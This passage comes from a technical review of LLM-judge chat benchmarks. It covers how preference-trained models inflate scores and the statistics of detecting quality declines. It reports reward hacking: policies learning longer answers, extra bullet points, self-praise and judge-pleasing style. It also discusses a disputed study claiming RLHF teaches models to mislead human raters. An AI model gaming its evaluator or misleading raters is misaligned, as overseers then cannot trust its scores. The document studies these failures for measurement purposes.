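A milder and more ambiguous case is the version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO, which beat Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard or WildBench. Because the benchmarks use different scales, it helps to express the SimPO model's gain as a share of the gap between the ordinary 8B and 70B models:

| Score | Llama 3 8B | With SimPO | Llama 3 70B | Share of the gap closed |
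|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 190% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 22.6 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 169% |
| WB-Reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 64% |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 56% |

SimPO probably did improve the answers, since scores rose on every benchmark and Lin and colleagues saw gains in every category of WildBench task. The much larger gain on AlpacaEval is harder to explain. The length correction is not the cause, since the small model also leads on the raw win rate.

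The choice of tasks can explain only part of the difference, which Lin and colleagues attribute to both the tasks and the judging prompt. Requests for information are the most common kind of task on AlpacaEval, but even on WildBench's requests for information, the small model was about level with the large one, not ahead of it.

AlpacaEval's requests are also easier. If both models give a sound recipe, for example, the judge can compare little besides style, which preference training readily changes. AlpacaEval's judge also chooses between responses without a checklist or its own answer to compare them against, so its stylistic preferences may have more influence. All three benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the choice of judge alone cannot explain the difference.

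The SimPO model may also have learned from preferences that resemble those of GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge. Its AlpacaEval score would then partly measure how well it had learned the judge's preferences. Human votes could help decide between these explanations, but the WildBench leaderboard lists no Chatbot Arena rating for the model.

### An 8-billion-parameter model level with Claude

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to reason before answering ordinary chat requests, with a public reward model scoring only the final answer. They call this method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). Their best model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The WildBench scores in the table compare answers with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100.

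| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.1 | −7.0 | 5.1 |
| Same, after RLMT | 58.7 | 50.4 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1 | 47.8 | 39.3 |

The small model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AlpacaEval and WildBench but fell far behind on Arena-Hard v2. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the large share of mathematics and coding in Arena-Hard v2, which is plausible because they trained the model on conversational prompts. This explanation also implies that AlpacaEval and WildBench scores are weak evidence of whether the model can do technical work as well as Claude.

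They also consider WildBench less susceptible to reward hacking than AlpacaEval because of its checklists. One of their own experiments supports this. They repeated the training from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, once with the usual reward model, Skywork, and once with a weaker one, ArmoRM:

| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
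|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.7 | −1.6 | 6.5 | 75.1 |
| After training with Skywork | 52.3 | 38.1 | 15.9 | 80.9 |
| After training with ArmoRM | 43.3 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 63.3 |

In the run trained with ArmoRM, the AlpacaEval score rose by nearly 14 points, while WildBench fell by 4 and a creative-writing benchmark fell by 12. Judged by AlpacaEval alone, the run would have looked like a success. WildBench's checklists may explain why its result differed from AlpacaEval's, although its harder tasks could also explain the difference.

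Another reason to doubt the WildBench result is that the training prompts came from WildChat, as WildBench's tasks did. The training prompts are unlikely to include the benchmark's tasks, because Lin and colleagues had those tasks withheld from WildChat's public release. But both sets come from the same population of users, so the policy was trained on the kind of request that WildBench contains.

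Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on prompts from two other datasets, which allows a rough test of this advantage. WildChat prompts raised the WildBench score by 2.6 points more than UltraFeedback prompts did, and by 15.9 points more than a random sample from Tülu 3, a broad training set with many mathematics prompts. On AlpacaEval, the differences were 5.0 and 9.6 points. WildBench's scale is twice as wide, so its differences equal about 1.3 and 8.0 points of win rate. WildChat prompts therefore helped at least as much on AlpacaEval, and there is little sign that they inflated WildBench scores in particular.

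Some reward hacking did occur in these runs. Bhaskar and colleagues compared answers before and after reinforcement learning on the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts, for policies with and without reasoning:

| Change during training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that end by inviting another question | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
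| Answers that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

These habits spread on the same prompts where scores rose, so the checklists did not prevent them. The best model also scored only 57.1 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey simple rules, down from 75.6 for the original Llama. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, because a preference model has trouble telling whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding commas. A benchmark judge that compares whole answers may overlook the same violations.

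Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The 8B policy with reasoning beat the one without in 62% of cases and beat Llama 3.1 70B in 60%. This small human comparison supports the benchmark's ranking.

But human raters also preferred Llama 3.1 70B to the 8B policy without reasoning in 60% of cases, whereas all three benchmarks ranked the 8B policy higher. On WildBench, it scored 33.2 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.3. With only 50 prompts, the human result could be chance. It could also mean that the policy had learned features that the benchmarks' judges overrate, since it had added nearly seven bullet points to its average answer.

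### Judges that favor their own kind

A judge may also favor answers that resemble its own. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, as Arena-Hard's judge, ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Judges favored answers from their own model family by about as much. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and naming the model behind each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so the judges seem to favor a kind of text rather than the model's name.

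Researchers disagree about how much self-preference is bias, since a judge that prefers its own answers may be right about them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own inferior answers more often than equally inferior answers from a model of similar ability. The comparison matters because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that this kind of uncertainty about the correct answer accounts for roughly 90% of measured self-preference.

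The influence of a judge's taste also seems to depend on the task. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) used judges to look for critical failures in step-by-step instructions, such as a missing waiting period in a property sale. Judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all ranked the models in the same order. Judges probably have less room for taste when they check for specific failures against a reference procedure than when they choose between two essays.

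A judge's bias is a danger if it grows during a training run, whereas a fixed bias would do little harm because it would raise every checkpoint's score by about the same amount. If GPT models supplied the training preferences, the policy's answers may come to resemble theirs, which would raise the scores a GPT judge gives. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to evidence that judges also favor models that merely behave like them.

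### What several judges can fix

Combining judges helps when they make different errors. If five judges each wrongly reject a good answer 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority does so only 16% of the time. If they all wrongly reject the same answers, the majority does too, and its error rate is 30%, no better than a single judge's.

Li and colleagues found that adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge alongside GPT-4 Turbo reduced the bias toward GPT models, as expected if the two judges don't share that preference. On WildBench, three judges from different companies agreed closely, and Lin and colleagues recommend using only one to save money. But the judges may agree because they make the same mistakes rather than because they are right.

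Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using a judge's verdict as the reward. Four judges from different companies and institutes were all strict, and all doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

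A majority vote of five judges did not help. Each model's training set contained only twelve correct answers about former capitals, and the vote rejected ten or eleven of them. After training, one model refused 85% of the new questions about former capitals whose answers it had known before, and the other refused 95%. In runs with individual judges, accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal such a loss, because the models refused other kinds of question less often.

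These judges had only 8 to 13 billion parameters. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the models kept answering, so a more knowledgeable judge fixed a problem that voting could not. More knowledge is less likely to correct a style preference that judges share, and such preferences generalize easily. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

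A judge that had no part in the training can still provide a useful check. Chang, Lo and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter judge to compute the reward and to score their benchmark of step-by-step instructions. In runs without length control, answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the reference length, and the researchers attributed the large score gains to length.

When they also rewarded answers for staying close to the reference's length, scores still rose by 10 to 13 points, and the gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the answers. The training judge was trained on GPT-5's grades, so Gemini's grades are the more independent evidence.

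### Are people a safer standard?

People can fall for the same tricks if they cannot check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper, claimed that ordinary preference training makes models better at convincing human raters without making them better at the task. It reported this effect in one experiment where a policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice, and in another where the policy wrote programs.

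Researchers who later examined the code found that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, too little to answer most of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing. When the researchers ran the original code, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming experiment, the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions.

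The critics repeated one of the story experiments with the full text, a newer policy and room to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result, and the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human raters.

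The original paper's first author replied that many teams shorten their inputs, and that withholding the story simulates raters who have no time to read it. The critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They dispute only that this experiment shows models doing so under standard conditions.

Human raters are more reliable at catching some failures than others. Anyone can see that an answer ignores the request, as happened in the run by Liu and colleagues. But a rater who judges an argument about a story without reading the story has no more information than the reward model had, and is likely to make the same mistakes.

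## How small a decline can the benchmarks detect?

These benchmarks score a checkpoint on at most about a thousand prompts, so part of any change in the score is chance. Different prompts, or new answers to the same prompts, would have given a slightly different score. If a decline in quality is smaller than this random error, the benchmark will probably not detect it. Adding prompts reduces the random error but not the judge's systematic bias.

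### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that whole population. For yes-or-no verdicts it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a win rate near 50%.

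| | AlpacaEval, 805 prompts | Arena-Hard, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 95% interval | ±3.5 | ±4.4 |
| Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, from overall scores | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Same, comparing prompt by prompt | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Smallest decline a prompt-by-prompt test will usually detect | 4.9 | 6.3 |

A true decline must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By this standard, detecting a three-point decline would take about 2,200 prompts, and a one-point decline nearly 20,000.

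Miller recommends about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference, but the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. The calculation also assumes that the answers involve no randomness, which greatly reduces the number of questions required.

AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability, and probabilities vary less than yes-or-no verdicts. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error would be 1.0 point. The real error is larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports three runs of each benchmark on 14 models. The standard deviation of AlpacaEval scores between runs averaged 1.24 points, even though the prompts stayed the same. The choice of prompts adds more error, as does estimating the effect of length for the length-controlled win rate.

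Arena-Hard collects 1,000 verdicts per model, two for each prompt on the same pair of answers. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the same mistake made the standard error about a third of the correct size.

### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

A prompt that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next, so comparing their verdicts prompt by prompt cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, the standard error of the difference is

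√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B).

If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference equals that of a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this rule of thumb roughly holds on many benchmarks, but all of them had right and wrong answers, and nobody has shown that it holds for LLM judges.

For example, suppose the judge gives two checkpoints the same verdict on 644 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Of the other 161, the early checkpoint alone wins 95 and the late one alone wins 66. The late checkpoint therefore wins 29 fewer prompts, and its win rate is 3.6 percentage points lower. If the checkpoints were equally good, the 161 prompts would split like coin flips, and the difference would have a standard deviation of √161, or 12.7 prompts. A gap of 29 is 2.3 times that, which is unlikely to be chance.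 Someone who had only the two overall win rates would find a gap of 1.4 standard errors and could not rule out chance.

### More answers and more verdicts

Wang divides the error into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers. In two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. Closely related models succeed and fail on much the same questions, so most of the remaining error comes from randomness in their answers. Sampling several answers per prompt may therefore reduce the error more than adding prompts.

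Averaging neighboring checkpoints has a similar effect. On 500 programming tasks, the difference between Wang's two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints. If a run has 30 AlpacaEval scores with independent errors of 1.8 points, the difference between the averages of the middle ten and the last ten has a standard error of 0.8 points. A decline of about 2.2 points is then detectable, although averaging blurs a short peak.

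*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the scatter of a run's last few checkpoints, which closely tracked the variation from different random seeds and data orders. This requires no extra training runs, but it is risky when a run is overoptimizing, because a steady decline over those checkpoints would count as noise.

The judge's verdicts also vary from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times each with identical settings. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In a separate test on the accuracy of summaries, each judge was 1 to 3 points more accurate when the majority of three verdicts was used instead of a single verdict. Switching off random sampling made the judges repeatable but slightly less accurate. *LLM Judges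 as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, warns that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

### MT-Bench's 80 questions

MT-Bench averages 160 grades, but it is safer to count only 80 independent questions, because the two turns of a conversation share a topic and a poor first answer often spoils the second. If the average grade per question has a standard deviation of 2 points on the 10-point scale, the standard error is 0.22 and the 95% interval is ±0.44. Even a question-by-question comparison of two models whose grades have a correlation of 0.5 will usually detect only a decline of 0.6 or more. Detecting a decline of 0.2 would take nearly 800 questions.

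In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the policy trained with LSC scored 5.54 on the first turn, compared with 5.15 for the starting model. That gain of 0.39 could be chance, but the fall to 2.15 under ordinary PPO is too large to be chance.

### Separability

Li and colleagues define separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes each score on many random resamples of the verdicts. They compared 20 models, or 190 pairs.

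| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 166 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench ranked the models nearly as well as the other two benchmarks, but its confidence intervals were so wide that the order of most pairs could have been reversed. Arena-Hard used fewer prompts than AlpacaEval but separated eight more pairs, probably because hard prompts widen the gaps between models. When Li and colleagues built a test from WildChat conversations, 250 prompts selected for difficulty and quality separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts.

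High separability does not mean that the ranking is right. A judge that simply counted words would separate most models with great confidence.

The 20 models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and Li and colleagues name checkpoints from one training run as a harder case. On AlpacaEval, two intervals of ±3.5 overlap unless the scores are at least seven points apart, so a run whose checkpoints all scored within six points of one another would have a separability of zero. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary, since a difference half as large as the gap this requires can be significant in a prompt-by-prompt test.

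*Olmo 3* reports a decline large enough to detect. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell from 78.6% after DPO to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1% after 2,300. The last drop, 5.1 points, is almost three times the standard deviation that rerunning the benchmark would produce in the difference between two scores, so it is probably real, but a drop half as large could have been noise.

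This decline may not be reward hacking, however. The training relied on verifiable rewards, and over the same steps the model gained 20 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following. Improving other skills may have reduced the model's conversational quality.

### Near the ceiling

The standard error shrinks as a win rate approaches 100%, but the effect of a decline on the score shrinks faster. The table shows what happens on 500 prompts when a policy loses 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale:

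| Win rate before | Win rate after | Fall | Standard error of one score | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 90.0% | 88.1% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 95.0% | 94.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Detecting this loss as reliably as at a score of 50% would take about 2.4 times as many prompts at 90% and 4.4 times as many at 95%. The need for more prompts already affects open models, since Rufus-Air scored 89% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.

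A stronger baseline would bring the scores back toward 50%, where a given decline is easiest to see. Researchers can also have the judge compare the late checkpoint directly with an early one. Two checkpoints that both beat the baseline 95% of the time will usually score close to 50% against each other.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Suppose a run has 30 equally good checkpoints, and each AlpacaEval score has an independent error with a standard error of 1.8 points. The largest of 30 such errors averages about two standard errors, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 3.6 points better than it is. This effect, called the winner's curse, can look like overoptimization, because the final checkpoint will on average score about 3.6 points below the apparent peak even though the model's quality hasn't declined.

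With the 1.24 points of rerun variation from *Olmo 3*, the exaggeration would be 2.5 points. Real errors are not fully independent, since an easy set of prompts raises every checkpoint's score together, but part of any reported fall from a run's best checkpoint to its last still comes from selecting the best one. Testing every pair of checkpoints has the same problem. Thirty checkpoints make 435 pairs, and with a 5% false-alarm rate about 22 of them would differ "significantly" by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts for the number of comparisons.

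The search agent in *What Broke & Why* shows how large the effect can be on a small test. Its developer chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% interval of ±16 points. The chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia dataset and 41.7% on a second dataset of factual questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighboring checkpoints swapped ranks.

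Statistical corrections can reduce the inflation in a winning score, but they cannot reliably identify the better model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that models remained hard to rank in simulations where their true scores differed by half a point.

The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. Scores on the selection set overstated the gain by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest set and 1.8 with the largest. Scoring only the original and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias.

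A fresh set of questions is especially important for detecting a decline. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study developers who choose a checkpoint on a set of questions and then test an updated version on the same set. The chosen checkpoint's score is too high, so the update looks worse by comparison than it is. Chen and Li use this bias as a safeguard against approving bad updates, but it produces false evidence of a decline when testing whether quality fell after the peak.

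Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score also makes the benchmark part of the optimization. If the judge gives self-praise higher scores, the highest-scoring checkpoint may be the one that praises itself most, and testing it on new prompts with the same judge will repeat the mistake. The second test therefore needs a different judge as well as new prompts. A team could choose a checkpoint by its AlpacaEval score and then report its Arena-Hard score from another company's judge. *Olmo 3* did something similar for long documents, using one benchmark during development and keeping another for the final checkpoints.

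Qi and colleagues chose step 150 partly based on its AlpacaEval score, but gains of 18 points or more in the length-controlled win rate are too large for that selection to explain.

### Counting reward hacking one prompt at a time

An average can stay level while some answers get better and others get worse. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for reward hacking on individual prompts in 12 settings, using policies about the size of GPT-2. The data consist of 61 rows of checkpoint scores and 1,920 transitions. Each transition compares the answers to one of 64 prompts at two successive checkpoints, and it counts as reward hacking if the reward rises and the grade from a Claude judge falls.

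| Reward | Judge's grade | Abahana's label | Aggressive PPO | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 | 127 |
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 | 100 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 | 122 |
| One or both unchanged | | Stagnation or mixed | 136 | 1,472 |

Aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty, had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.45% of its 256 transitions. In 3 of the 12 settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking although the checkpoint averages showed none.

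These figures are hard to interpret because the definition counts any fall in the grade larger than a hundred-millionth of a point. The judge gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10 without explaining it first. If the judge would give the same answer a 6 on one occasion and a 5 on another, that variation alone is enough for a rise in reward to be counted as reward hacking.

Chance alone would produce a similar rate. Under aggressive PPO, both the reward and the grade changed in 120 transitions. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, about 30 of these transitions would count as reward hacking, for a rate of 11.7%. Abahana's 95% interval, 10.2% to 18.8%, includes this rate. Across all settings, there is weak evidence that the grade falls more often when the reward rises. Among transitions where both changed, the grade fell in 56% of those with a rising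 reward and 45% of those with a falling one.

The finding about averages has the same weakness. Some grades will fall by chance even in a run that is improving, and in one of the three settings the evidence is a single transition. At the checkpoint level, Abahana found reward hacking in 4 of 31 transitions, but in none after raising the threshold to 0.1 points. The average grade from a second judge, GPT-4o mini, moved in the opposite direction from Claude's in 14 of the 31, close to the half expected if most changes in the averages were noise.

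Abahana also trained a model to predict which transitions would become reward hacking. Given one transition that did and one that did not, the model rated the first as riskier 82% of the time. The strongest predictor was a high previous grade, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Both patterns are consistent with regression to the mean, since a grade that was high by chance tends to fall next time and a reward that was low by chance tends to rise.

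Some of the cases are real failures. When asked about tax software, one policy first named H&R Block and TurboTax, but a later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, while the grade given by Claude dropped from 6 to 2 and the one given by GPT-4o mini dropped from 7 to 4. Prompt-by-prompt records are useful for finding answers like these to read, even if the overall rate is unreliable.

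A control would show how much of the rate is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be due to chance. Abahana could do the same by sampling two sets of answers from one checkpoint, scoring both, and counting how many pairs meet the definition of reward hacking. Only a rate above that baseline would be evidence that training caused reward hacking.
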